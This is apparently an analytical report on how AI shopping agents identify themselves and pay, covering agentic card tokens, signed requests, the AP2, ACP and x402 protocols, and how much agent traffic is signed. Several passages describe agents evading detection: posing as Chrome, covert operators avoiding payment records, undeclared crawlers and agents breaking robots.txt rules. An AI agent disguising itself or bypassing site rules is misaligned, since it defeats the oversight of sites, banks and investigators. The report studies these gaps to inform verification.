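In one version, Maya uses a registered agent. She approves the purchase on her phone, and the agent's platform obtains a payment token that works only today, at shop.example, for up to $100. The agent signs its requests as it browses and pays. The shop checks the signatures, recognises Maya from the ID token and confirms that the hash matches the card details in the form. The network replaces the payment token with her card details, and her bank, which can see that an agent is making the purchase, approves it.

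In the other version, the agent is a program on Maya's laptop that works in her usual browser, and she has given it her card number. It opens the same pages, types the number into the same fields and buys the same shoes, but it doesn't sign anything. If her bank asks her to confirm the purchase in its app, she does, because she wants the shoes.

| Who holds the record | Agent pays with an agentic token | Agent types the ordinary card number |
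|---|---|---|
| The shop's website | Requests signed by an agent in the network's directory | Unsigned requests from Maya's browser and home connection |
| The shop's order system | The token, the agent's key and Maya's ID token | Maya's card details, name and address, as for any order |
| The card network | A payment with a token issued for an agent | An ordinary online card payment |
| Maya's bank | A payment it can recognise as an agent's | An ordinary online card payment, possibly with her confirmation |

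The right-hand column contains no record that would reveal the agent. The bank's extra check makes the agent harder to detect, because it adds good evidence that Maya was there. The agent may keep its own log, but that is on her laptop. A detector would have to judge only from how the agent moved through the site, such as how fast it read pages and filled in the form.

Saved cards make it even harder to tell from the payment records whether an agent made a purchase. If shop.example had stored Maya's card as a token, the payment in the right-hand column would carry a token too. That token would belong to the shop's stored-card system and would look the same whether Maya or her agent placed the order.

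The order system in the left-hand column also depends on the shop keeping the right data. Mastercard recommends storing the agent's and consumer's identifiers with each order, along with a marker that an agent placed it and a note of what the consumer wanted. A shop that checks the signature when the request arrives and then discards it won't have this record when Maya returns the shoes a month later.

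### When only some of them know

The signature and the token are sent separately, so a registered agent can buy from a shop that doesn't check signatures. The checkout form accepts the token because it looks like a card number. The shop then takes the order without realising that an agent placed it, although the card network and the bank know.

An agent can also sign its requests but pay with an ordinary card. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* puts ChatGPT's agent mode among the agents that sites can identify but that carry no payment-network credentials. The agent signs with the general Web Bot Auth tag. If its user pays by typing in a card number, the shop can know that an agent was involved, but the bank can't tell from the card details. Someone would have to match the shop's log with the bank's records to learn that an agent had made that payment.

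This limits what an investigator could learn from a bank or card network alone. A payment without an agentic token might come from a person, an agent the shop has already identified, or an agent that nobody has identified.

### Agents outside the card schemes

Mastercard does not expect every honest agent to join. Its playbook describes "consumer-owned agents", which are local agents that people install themselves. The most popular, an open-source program called OpenClaw, has millions of users. These agents can shop the way Maya's laptop agent does, and none carries credentials from a card network.

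Mastercard tells merchants to treat agents without credentials as customers. Its guide says the missing credentials do "not make this traffic malicious", and the playbook compares blocking such agents with blocking mobile browsers in 2010. It suggests letting all agents browse freely and checking those without credentials at checkout. A shop might ask the user to log in, confirm by email or text message, or accept a purchase limit. It can also use 3-D Secure, but Mastercard says an agent generally cannot complete the bank's challenge for the cardholder, so the user has to step in. A newer version of 3-D Secure lets the cardholder confirm separately through the bank's app.

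Mastercard recommends skipping the standard 3-D Secure challenge for registered agents, and not treating a failed challenge as a sign of fraud, because the agent's platform has already checked the cardholder's identity.

The advice conflicts with the idea that an agent without credentials is suspect. One of the companies that issue the credentials is telling shops that many agents without them belong to genuine buyers. The company also admits that a merchant cannot tell an honest user's copy of an open-source agent from a criminal's copy. Some agents without these credentials may sign with Web Bot Auth, which would distinguish them from anonymous software. The playbook still recommends normal checkout checks for them, because signing only identifies them.

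### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong?

Visa and Mastercard apply their existing chargeback rules to agents' purchases, and merchants can't make customers waive their right to dispute one. According to Mastercard's guide, rules written for human shoppers don't fully fit these purchases, and the networks are working on new ones. Barchart's *5 must read analyst questions from Visa's Q1 earnings call* reports that Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said on the call that cardholders would be protected from fraud and that Visa's rules would evolve.

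Fraud is the simpler case, because the cardholder did not authorise a purchase that a thief's agent made with a stolen card. Blame is harder to assign when Maya asks for size 8 and the agent orders size 9. She authorised the agent to buy shoes, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Mastercard expects disputes of this kind, as well as complaints from people who have forgotten that they told an agent to buy something. It says a merchant who contests such a dispute must show that the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it.

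American Express goes further than the other two: its Agent Purchase Protection covers eligible cardholders for losses when a registered agent makes a mistake. This gives users a reason to choose a registered agent. Maya would lose the cover if she let her laptop agent type in her card number.

The records matter even to people who aren't looking for covert agents, because they can help settle disputes. If the registered agent orders the wrong size, the shop can produce the agent's signature and, if it collected them, Maya's instructions. If the laptop agent makes the same mistake, the shop sees an ordinary order under her name and cannot show on its own that software placed it. It would have to rely on the customer to explain what happened, and a dishonest customer could deny making the purchase at all, although a confirmation in the bank's app would count against that claim.

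### How many purchases agents make

The schemes are in live use. By autumn 2025, Mastercard had enabled Agent Pay for Citi and US Bank cardholders, and it planned to include all its US cardholders by mid-November. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, could use Mastercard's agentic tokens. Mastercard has since completed live agent payments in Thailand and Latin America. In Visa's Agentic Ready programme, banks test agent payments with live cards at real merchants. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected to double that number in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

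Agents still make few purchases. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. McInerney expected agents' purchases to remain "very small" beside the rest of Visa's business through 2027. Visa had forecast millions of agent purchases by the 2026 holiday season. Even ten million would be less than 0.004% of its yearly total, though that total also includes payments in physical shops.

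Hobart-Williams gives an estimate, which Mastercard cited in July 2026, that agents are involved in 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. The average purchase involving an agent would then be worth about half as much as the average online purchase. Far more people use agents to browse than to pay. According to an April 2026 figure from Visa, nearly 47% of US shoppers used an AI agent for at least one shopping activity.

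Purchases like the one by Maya's laptop agent are easy to leave out of any such estimate, because card records do not show that an agent made them. Even if every purchase in the 0.4% carried an agentic token, 996 of every 1,000 online purchases would not. Nearly all of those would be made by people, so a bank could not identify the agents among them by looking for a missing token.

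## How do agent payment protocols prove that a person authorised a purchase?

When an AI agent places an order, the shop may want to know which agent it is and what its user allowed it to buy. A Web Bot Auth signature only helps identify the agent. An agent from a well-known company can sign every request correctly and still order shoes its user didn't authorise, and an unknown agent may have its user's full permission.

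Three open protocols from 2025 cover payments by agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's permission in signed mandates. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, gives the agent a payment token with narrow limits. x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets software pay from a digital-currency wallet without requiring proof that a person agreed.

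Andrew Shikiar writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it is still unresolved who or what is "really on the other end" when an agent starts a transaction. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in.

### Mandates in AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025, with support from more than 60 firms. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, the protocol at that time had an intent mandate for the user's request, a cart mandate for the final basket, and a payment mandate.

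The current version of AP2, 0.2, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop, while a Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which approves a particular basket at a particular price. The open Checkout Mandate does roughly the same job as the old intent mandate, and the closed one replaces the cart mandate, although AP2's website still uses the name "CartMandate" in places.

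Google released version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups are continuing to develop the specification. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes payment while the user is away as the main addition.

Besides the agent, the shop and its payment processor, a purchase involves a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's payment details. It also involves a trusted surface, the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prohibits AI models from running the trusted surface. The designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text on a web page takes control of an agent, so they treat every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. The agent drafts the mandates,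 but only the trusted surface can use the key that signs for the user.

### Buying shoes while the user is away

One of the tasks in AP2's documentation is "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". Suppose Maya gives her agent this task on Monday, when the shoes cost $120 at shop.example.

1. The agent repeats the task back to her and drafts two records. The open Checkout Mandate allows one pair of these shoes, in size 8, from shop.example. The open Payment Mandate allows a payment from her card to shop.example of at most $99.99. Both include the agent's public key and expire after a week.
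2. The trusted surface, perhaps her wallet app, shows her both drafts. She confirms with her fingerprint, the app signs them with her key, and she puts her phone away.
3. On Thursday the price falls to $95, including delivery. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed checkout listing the shoes and the total.
4. The agent's software creates a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for this basket, and signs both with the agent's own key.
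5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and confirms that the payment is within Maya's limits. It then issues a payment token for this purchase, which it may obtain from the card network.
6. The agent gives the shop the token and the open and closed Checkout Mandates. The shop confirms that the closed mandate matches the basket and that the open one allows it, then asks its processor to take the payment.
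7. The processor checks the Payment Mandates that came with the token, takes the $95 and signs a Payment Receipt. The shop signs a Checkout Receipt with the order number.

The purchase leaves seven signed records, linked by hashes. Both closed mandates include a hash of the shop's signed checkout, and each also includes a hash of the open mandate it relies on. A thief who copied the closed Payment Mandate could not use it for another basket. Copying the open mandates would not help either, because only the agent's private key can produce closed mandates that match them.

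The split also protects Maya's privacy. Her price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which is not meant for the shop. Unless the shop processes its own payments, it should not learn that she would have paid $99.99. If she had approved several shops, the agent could show each one only the part of the mandate that concerns it.

The limit applies to the whole payment, so shoes at $96 with $5 for delivery would fail the check. A company must treat any condition that its software does not recognise as unmet. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet Maya's conditions can ask for her to come back and approve the exact basket.

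AP2 is weaker at stopping an agent from buying twice. If Maya had approved two shops and both cut their prices on Thursday, the agent could sign purchases for a pair at each. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing the permission unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, but relies on the ordinary code around the AI model to control what the agent signs. The credential provider, the network or the processor may reject the second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

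### When the user is present

If Maya stays to approve the purchase herself, no open mandates are needed. The shop signs the checkout, the trusted surface shows her the exact shoes and price, and she signs the closed mandates with her key.

| Record | Who signs if the user is away | Who signs if the user is present |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user | Not used |
| Open Payment Mandate | The user | Not used |
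| Checkout | The shop | The shop |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent | The user |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent | The user |
| Payment Receipt | The payment processor | The payment processor |
| Checkout Receipt | The shop | The shop |

The agent signs nothing in the right-hand column. Someone reading these records later could see what Maya approved, but might not be able to tell which agent chose the shoes.

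### Whose signature counts as the user's?

"The user" in the table can mean either of two signers. In one arrangement, an issuer such as Maya's bank puts a digital credential in her wallet in advance, and her wallet signs with the credential's key. A shop that trusts the issuer can accept her mandates from any agent she chooses.

In the other, the company that provides the agent shows Maya the mandate in its own app, obtains her consent and signs for her with its own key. She needs no credential, but every shop has to decide which agent companies to trust, and the mandate proves only that the company vouches for her consent. The signature would still be valid if the company lied or an attacker gained use of its key.

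Even a signature from Maya's own wallet shows only that she approved the text on the screen. That proof would settle some of the disputes card networks expect. If her mandate lists the product code for size 8, the shop must reject an order for size 9. But if the agent wrote the code for size 9 and Maya approved it without noticing, the record would count against her. AP2 provides the evidence, and the card networks decide who bears the loss.

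AP2 does not require anyone to identify the agent. According to its documentation, it is "designed to constrain Agent behaviors without them having to be inherently trustworthy". A shop that wants to deal only with known agents must arrange this through the wider shopping protocol. The mandate identifies the agent's company if the company signs it, but if Maya's wallet signs, the agent could use a key it had just generated, and the records would not identify its operator.

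An agent's operator could stay unnamed in an AP2 purchase, but paying anonymously is harder, at least by card, because the bank knows whose card it is. To stay anonymous, a criminal would need a stolen or fraudulent identity.

### Getting the proof to the bank

A mandate helps the bank only if the bank can see it, and ordinary card payments have no routine way to pass on what a user told an agent. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a second standard, Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and which the FIDO Alliance has also taken over. It records the user's permission in a form that the shop, the card network and the bank can each check without relying on the agent company's logs. It works with AP2 but does not depend on it.

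EMVCo, the technical body that manages shared specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. A bank may already recognise from an agentic token that an agent is paying. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would also let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised the agent to buy.

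AP2 is at an early stage. Its sample programs simulate payment companies and don't move real money. According to its documentation, mandates are expected to become critical "in the near future", when users delegate whole purchases. The documentation still contains errors. For instance, price limits should be whole numbers of cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, which a program following the rule would reject or read as about a dollar.

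### The Agentic Commerce Protocol and its payment token

OpenAI and Stripe released ACP in September 2025 along with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. A shop that adopts ACP gives agents an interface meant for software. The agent sends a basket and a delivery address, and the shop replies with the total.

Suppose Maya sees the shoes for $95 in a chat and presses "buy". The company behind the chat sends her card details to a payment firm, which returns a short-lived token that works only at shop.example and for at most $95. The agent passes the token to the shop, which charges it. Stripe calls its version a Shared Payment Token. Adyen, another payment processor, supports the same specification.

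The token limits the damage from a mistake or theft, but Maya does not sign it, so the shop relies on the chat company's assurance that she pressed the button. Under AP2, the shop could check a mandate that her wallet had signed.

The April 2026 specification added a way for a user to connect an agent to their account with a shop. According to Stripe, this uses OAuth 2.0, a common method for letting one service act on a user's account at another without the user sharing their password. If Maya connected her agent, the shop would know which account the agent was using, though the account might be in a false name.

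The Agentic Commerce Protocol's website states that any AI agent can call a checkout that uses the protocol, and that businesses may accept or decline by agent or by transaction. According to xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*, a payments vendor's guide, the agent's platform identifies itself with a bearer token, a secret text that works like a password, and does not have to sign its requests. An unfamiliar agent could therefore try to buy, but it would need a payment token from a firm that has the buyer's card details. The buyer could hide their identity from that firm only by using somebody else's card or a false account.

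OpenAI closed Instant Checkout in March 2026. Eco, which sells digital-currency services, reports that only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it. According to the research firm Forrester, most merchants with apps inside ChatGPT now appear to send customers to their own websites to pay. These purchases end at an ordinary checkout, where the shop may have no record of what the AI did beforehand.

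The protocol is still being developed, although the product has ended. Meta has joined OpenAI and Stripe as a maintainer. The April 2026 version added carts and order tracking, and it lets a shop announce its support in a file at a fixed web address. Lumar's *ACP*, a page from a company that analyses websites, reports that a search in October 2026 found no shop or platform publishing the file, and describes adoption as receding. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol handles the parts of a purchase that AP2 does not. Two of ACP's maintainers, Stripe and Meta, joined its technical council in April 2026, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce, according to *The Agentic Commerce Frontier* (2026).

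### Paying from a wallet with x402

Web servers include a status code in each response, such as 404 for a missing page. The code 402 has meant "Payment Required" since 1997, but for decades no standard described how to pay. Coinbase published one, x402, in May 2025.

Suppose that Maya's agent wants to know whether the shoes are likely to get cheaper, and a data service sells price histories for one cent. In the sequence that Cloudflare's *x402* sets out:

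1. The agent asks for the price history.
2. The server answers with the number 402 and a header that gives the price, the digital currency it accepts, the payment network and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment, either itself or through an outside service called a facilitator, and has it recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep.
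5. The server sends the price history and confirms that it has received the money.

The wallet's signature shows that whoever controls its private key approved the payment, and an agent can hold that key. Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, describes the payment step as "No human approval needed". Maya may have decided how much money to put in the wallet, but the seller sees no record of that decision.

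x402 doesn't require anyone to identify the agent either. Cloudflare says any client that requests a paid resource can pay without an account or access key. The seller learns the wallet's address, a long string that anyone can create for free, so a person can pay without giving a name. The payer may still be traceable. Ledgers such as Base's are public, so an investigator can follow the payments from one address, and an exchange that sold the currency may know who bought it. A seller can also require the agent to identify itself, for example with a Web Bot Auth signature.

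The second version of x402 renamed the payment headers and announced a new header for signing in with a wallet. A seller could use the new header to recognise a returning customer, but would still not learn the customer's name.

Spark's *x402* cites Coinbase figures of 165 million transactions by April 2026, worth about $50 million in total, and 69,000 active AI agents. The average payment was about 30 cents, which is more typical of buying data than physical goods. The agent count may be unreliable because an x402 payment looks the same whether an AI model or a simple script makes it.

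Other groups are developing similar systems. Stripe and Tempo have launched the Machine Payments Protocol for payments between agents, with Visa as a design partner. The IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), an unfinished internet draft from September, proposes a general way to answer a 402 request and leaves each payment method to be defined in separate documents.

Sellers that want both a wallet payment and evidence that a person authorised it can combine protocols. AP2's developers provide a sample in which an agent pays through x402 under mandates the user signed before leaving.

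### What the records offer an investigator

An AP2 purchase leaves good records, but several companies hold them. The agent or the shop can produce the Checkout Mandate and its receipt. The credential provider, the network or the processor may have the payment records. An investigator who obtained both sets could match them by the hash of the shop's checkout and learn what the user allowed, what the agent bought and when. AP2 does not specify how long the companies must keep their records or how to retrieve them, so the investigator would need the companies' cooperation or a legal order.

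With x402, the investigator could read the ledger without anyone's help. The entries would show how much one address had paid another, but not whether an AI agent had made the payment or who ran that agent.

A covert operator can avoid all these records by using the checkout that shops provide for people, and honest agents, such as the one on Maya's laptop, may use it too. According to AP2's specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the exchange of mandates when the user is present. AP2 also has an error message for cases where a shop does not support mandates, and an agent may respond to it by using a conventional checkout. Google also has a shopping feature, separate from its commerce protocol, that buys directly on a shop's website at the user's request.

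## Which agents sign today, and what do they gain or lose by it?

OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all run agents that sign at least some of their web requests. Only OpenAI describes signing as routine. Google calls its signing experimental, Amazon introduced its signing as a preview, and Meta had not announced its signing by the end of October 2026. All four run these agents in the cloud.

### The operators that sign

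OpenAI's agent began signing on 25 July 2025, according to DataDome, a company that sells bot detection. In August the programmer Simon Willison found that a request from the agent carried Chrome's User-Agent, and that only the signature headers showed it came from OpenAI.

The agent is now the Cloud browser in a product called ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's guide for website owners, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, every request the browser sends carries the signature headers. In a version of the guide from around August 2026, OpenAI warned that the browser could not yet sign in to websites or complete payments. By late November OpenAI had removed the warning and was encouraging partner sites to let the browser through at sign-in and checkout. OpenAI still tells sites to recognise its search crawler by name and by a published list of IP addresses, rather than by signature.

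Google added Google-Agent to its public list of bots on 20 March 2026 and published instructions for checking the agent's signatures on 4 May, according to Google's *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says the company signs only some of the agent's requests. It says Google is being cautious because the standard may still change and because websites have spent decades building systems around names and IP addresses. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well. A site that treated every unsigned request from Google-Agent as fake would block some genuine ones.

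Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Browser is a cloud browser that other companies rent for their agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) presents signing as a way to get past the CAPTCHAs, rate limits and blocks that often stop an agent until a person steps in. In September 2026 Rijo reported that Amazon was signing with one key for the whole service and planned to give customers separate keys. With a shared key, a site can tell that an agent uses Amazon's browser but not which customer it belongs to. Kernel, a smaller company that hosts browsers for agents, already lets customers sign with their own keys and publish them on their own domains.

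Meta's personal agent, Muse, browses and shops for people from cloud servers. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to Arkose Labs, a security company, and at first it did not identify itself to websites. Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at DataDome, began noticing signed requests from Muse and one of Meta's crawlers around 12 October. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he still saw only a "relatively small number" of them at the end of the month. At that point, Meta's documentation described no way to verify its bots except by IP address.

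Muse doesn't fit well with the premise that honest agents sign. Meta has plenty of engineers, but it released this shopping agent to the public without a signature. Arkose Labs classes Muse and another personal agent, Instinct, as "non-disclosing good agents". A site that had started flagging unsigned agents in September would have flagged Muse's users.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of how agents identify themselves. It covers 30 general-purpose agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that the public could use without engineering skills and that either attracted wide interest or came from a major developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each agent as of the end of 2025, using public documents, websites and demonstrations. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Just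 under a quarter replied, and four sent substantive comments.

Of the 30 agents, only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Seven published a stable User-Agent and a list of IP addresses, an older way to let sites verify them. Six used a User-Agent like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses, which makes their visits resemble a person's. One developer, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets around anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

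For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. That count covers disclosure to the people an agent deals with as well as to websites, and 13 of the 30 products are business platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the customer. They relied on what companies had written down and did not run the agents and inspect their requests, so some of the 21 may identify themselves without any document mentioning it.

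The index covers popular, finished products. It leaves out development tools, which is probably why Amazon's browser does not appear as a second signer. It also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, which are the ones a treaty inspector would most want to know about.

### How much agent traffic carries a signature?

No one has published a measurement of how much agent traffic is signed. Several companies publish figures for automated traffic, but they count different things, and most of the traffic they count comes from crawlers.

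Cloudflare's figures are the most quoted. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that "agent traffic", which it uses to mean all non-human traffic, has passed 50% of internet traffic. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare measured it at 57.4% of requests for web pages in the week to 5 June 2026. Much of that is crawling. In June, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify were for collecting AI training data.

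*The Agentic Web Index* from Known Agents, a company that tracks bots on more than 5,000 websites, put bots at 35% of visits in August 2026. It lists those visits by type, from search engine crawlers at 22.8% down to the smallest listed type at 0.2%. Software that uses a real browser to carry out tasks for a person has its own category, but that category isn't listed, so its share is presumably below 0.2%. However, Known Agents can count only the agents it recognises, and it could easily mistake an agent in an ordinary browser for a human.

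DataDome comes closest to measuring agents in the sense used here. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that the company recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI bots and agents in the third quarter of 2026. Two Meta crawlers made half of them. Agentic browsers, as DataDome calls them, made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. That was still under 1% of an average month's AI traffic.

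Muse made a third of September's agentic browser requests and had not started signing, so less than two thirds of the requests were signed. ChatGPT's cloud browser made more requests than Muse, so if OpenAI signs every request, as its guide indicates, more than a third were signed. This rough estimate covers only the agents that one company recognised on its own network. A signature makes an agent much easier to recognise, so the signed share among all agents is probably lower.

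Muse alone made 29.1 million requests on DataDome's network in the 12 days from 22 September, before Segura saw any signatures. In a sample of its traffic, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments, shopping carts and forms. A legitimate agent was therefore sending many unsigned requests to sensitive pages.

### What happens to an agent that gives its name

Chen and colleagues found that 21% of the most popular websites refused a visitor that identified itself as ChatGPT-User. This is the best evidence of what an agent loses by identifying itself, but its reliability depends on how well the researchers ruled out other causes for the refusals.

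Chen and colleagues used the same software and internet connection to request each page 18 times within a minute or two, three times as Chrome and once under each of 15 other names. They made the Chrome requests at the start, at the end and at a random point between, and counted a refusal only if all three had succeeded. This excludes sites that were down or that refuse everybody after a few quick visits. Of the 10,000 domains on their list, 4,705 distinct sites passed this test. When they repeated the refused requests four or five days later, sites refused 98.6% of them again.

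Sites also turn away visitors that don't use AI names. A visitor falsely calling itself Googlebot, Google's search crawler, was refused by 22% of sites, and a common scripting tool by 23%. AI training crawlers were refused most often, by 25 to 28% of sites. Beyond the top 10,000 sites, the share refusing AI fetchers that read pages at a user's request fell to between 8 and 11%.

Most of the refusals come from a few companies that filter traffic. Cloudflare and Akamai stand in front of 49% of the sites and account for 75% of the refusals, and the two treat unfamiliar names very differently:

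| Name the visitor gave | Refused behind Cloudflare | Refused behind Akamai |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 27% | 45% |
| An unknown research bot | 0.9% | 32% |

Sites behind Akamai restrict bots in general. Sites behind Cloudflare block recognized AI names and let almost anything else through, so a new operator would lose little there by using an honest but little-known name.

A refusal can matter a lot to the user. Chen and colleagues had six AI models answer questions about 38 refused pages, using only what the site had sent. The answers nearly always differed materially from those based on the real page.

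The study also shows that proof of identity removes most of the penalty. Sites had refused 180 pages to the researchers' imitation of Anthropic's fetcher. The real fetcher received 77% of them and declined to fetch 14% because of the site's published rules or an opt-out, while sites blocked only 2%.

But the fetcher proved its identity by IP address, and Chen and colleagues could not test whether a signature works as well, because they could not sign as an AI company. They argue that it should, and that signatures would help operators who have no IP addresses of their own. That seems likely, since Cloudflare and Akamai both check signatures automatically, but it is still an inference. The only comparison of signed and unsigned visits they cite is a developer's probe of 300 sites, which looked for differences in content and found very few.

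### What a valid signature gets an agent

A signature lets a site's owner decide whether to admit or block a particular agent. Akamai tells its customers that they may allow, challenge, delay or block a validly signed bot. OpenAI's guide asks owners who use Akamai to create a custom category for OpenAI's browser and set it to "Allow". Owners who use Cloudflare can find the browser in a list of personal agents, each with its own setting. Only the hosting service Vercel lets the browser in without any action from the owner.

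A site can also check signatures itself, though this takes work. Engineers at SeatGeek, which sells event tickets, built their own check for OpenAI's agent. They warn about mistakes such as including search terms in the page's path or adding a second pair of quotation marks around the directory's address, either of which makes a valid signature fail.

Signing requests and passing Cloudflare's review may not be enough to get a small operator's agent listed. According to Agent Community, a blog critical of Cloudflare's scheme, an agent must also send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic drops off. A hobbyist's agent that visits a few hundred pages a month could therefore be left off the list even if it signs every request correctly.

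An agent loses almost nothing by signing at sites that do not check signatures. OpenAI's agent sends Chrome's User-Agent alongside its signature, so it looks like Chrome to a site that ignores the signature. It avoids the refusals that ChatGPT-User gets because of its name, unless the site identifies it some other way. This may be the best option an honest operator has at present, though it relies on Chrome's name to get past sites that would refuse an agent if they recognised one.

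### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and a browser with a built-in agent, of "stealth" crawling. Perplexity publishes names for its crawler and for the fetcher that reads pages for its users. Cloudflare said Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers that posed as an ordinary browser and crawled sites that had blocked the declared ones.

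According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity says AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for a user. On this view, a site's robots.txt file does not apply to them, because a human assistant would not consult it either. This argument does not by itself justify disguising an assistant, since an assistant could ignore robots.txt while identifying itself.

A site can enforce its rules only against visitors it recognises. The published evidence on whether AI companies respect robots.txt is mixed. Known Agents finds that bots follow it 98.5% of the time. According to Digiday, TollBit, which helps publishers charge for access by AI, found that 30% of visits by AI scrapers in the last quarter of 2025 broke explicit rules. For ChatGPT-User the figure was 42%. TollBit counts only AI bots, and its publishers are more likely than most sites to have set rules against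 them, which may explain much of the gap between its findings and those of Known Agents.

Many sites no longer depend on robots.txt. In Chen and colleagues' data, 88% of the refusals of AI fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt allowed them, so an operator that follows the file and gives its name can still be refused. Chen and colleagues cite the Perplexity case as an example of what such refusals encourage. In 61% of the cases where a site refused an AI name, their software got the page simply by calling itself Chrome.

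Staying undeclared also has risks. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent when shopping on Amazon's site. But if Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it with a single rule.

### Paying for access

Some sites would rather charge AI companies than refuse them. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare opened pay per crawl to a limited group of users. It lets a site respond to a crawler with the 402 payment code, which x402 also uses, instead of the page. Cloudflare began accepting signatures as proof of a bot's identity on the same day. Rijo links the two because a site has to know which crawler is requesting a page in order to charge for it.

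An AI company that has agreed to pay a publisher has a reason to sign, because it needs the publisher's site to recognise its agent. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. A company that would rather not pay has less reason to sign, since a signature makes it easier to bill and an agent that passes for a person reads the same page for free.

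So far, sites charge for access much less often than they refuse it outright. Only 3.9% of the refusals that Chen and colleagues recorded for AI names were requests for payment.

Payment may also become a substitute for identity. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Cloudflare extended paid access from crawlers to any caller and any resource, and that identity is optional. A site that mainly wants to be paid for its pages may not mind who pays, and an agent that can pay for access has less need to sign.

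### When signing pays

Signing most benefits an agent that sites would recognise as automated anyway. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and similar infrastructure, which few human shoppers use. A site can detect this without a signature, but it can't tell whether the software belongs to Meta or to a card thief renting machines in the same data centre. Signing therefore reveals little that Meta could have hidden, and it lets Meta prove that the agent is its own, which is especially useful at checkout. This may be why Meta began signing within weeks of the launch.

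Agents with well-known names gain more from signing, because impostors use those names and sites respond by refusing any visitor that uses them without proof. Agents also gain more if their operators want them to pay with a card network's agentic tokens, since Visa and Mastercard require signatures from the agents they approve.

An agent in a full browser on an ordinary connection is in a different position because it can pass for a person. Chen and colleagues used an automated Chrome browser as their stand-in for a human visitor, with the setting that announces automation switched off. When they gave that browser ChatGPT-User's name and changed nothing else, 19% of the sites that had served it refused. A signature that worked perfectly could at best restore access to those sites, leaving the agent with no more pages than it had while passing for a person. The study does not show how many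 sites detected the automation, because its sample left out sites that refused the browser before the name change.

A local agent like the one on Maya's laptop is in this position. It already has her browser, her home connection and her logins. If it signed, the shops that welcome agents would treat it much as they do now, and the others would have a way to block it. The same is true of any agent whose work a site dislikes, even lawful work such as comparing the site's prices with a rival's.

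Unless a law or contract requires a signature, the operators with the least reason to sign are those whose agents look most like people. Many of these operators are honest. They would have more reason to sign if sites became good at spotting unsigned agents and treated them worse than signed ones. The argument's first premise, that honest agents sign, therefore partly depends on its second, that a detector can tell agents from people.

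## Could every agent be made to sign, and at what cost?

Operators whose agents pass for people gain little by signing, so someone would have to compel them. Network companies, websites, card networks and lawmakers could all apply pressure, but most of that pressure would fall on operators of cloud agents, who already have the best reasons to sign.

### Refusal, terms of service and card rules

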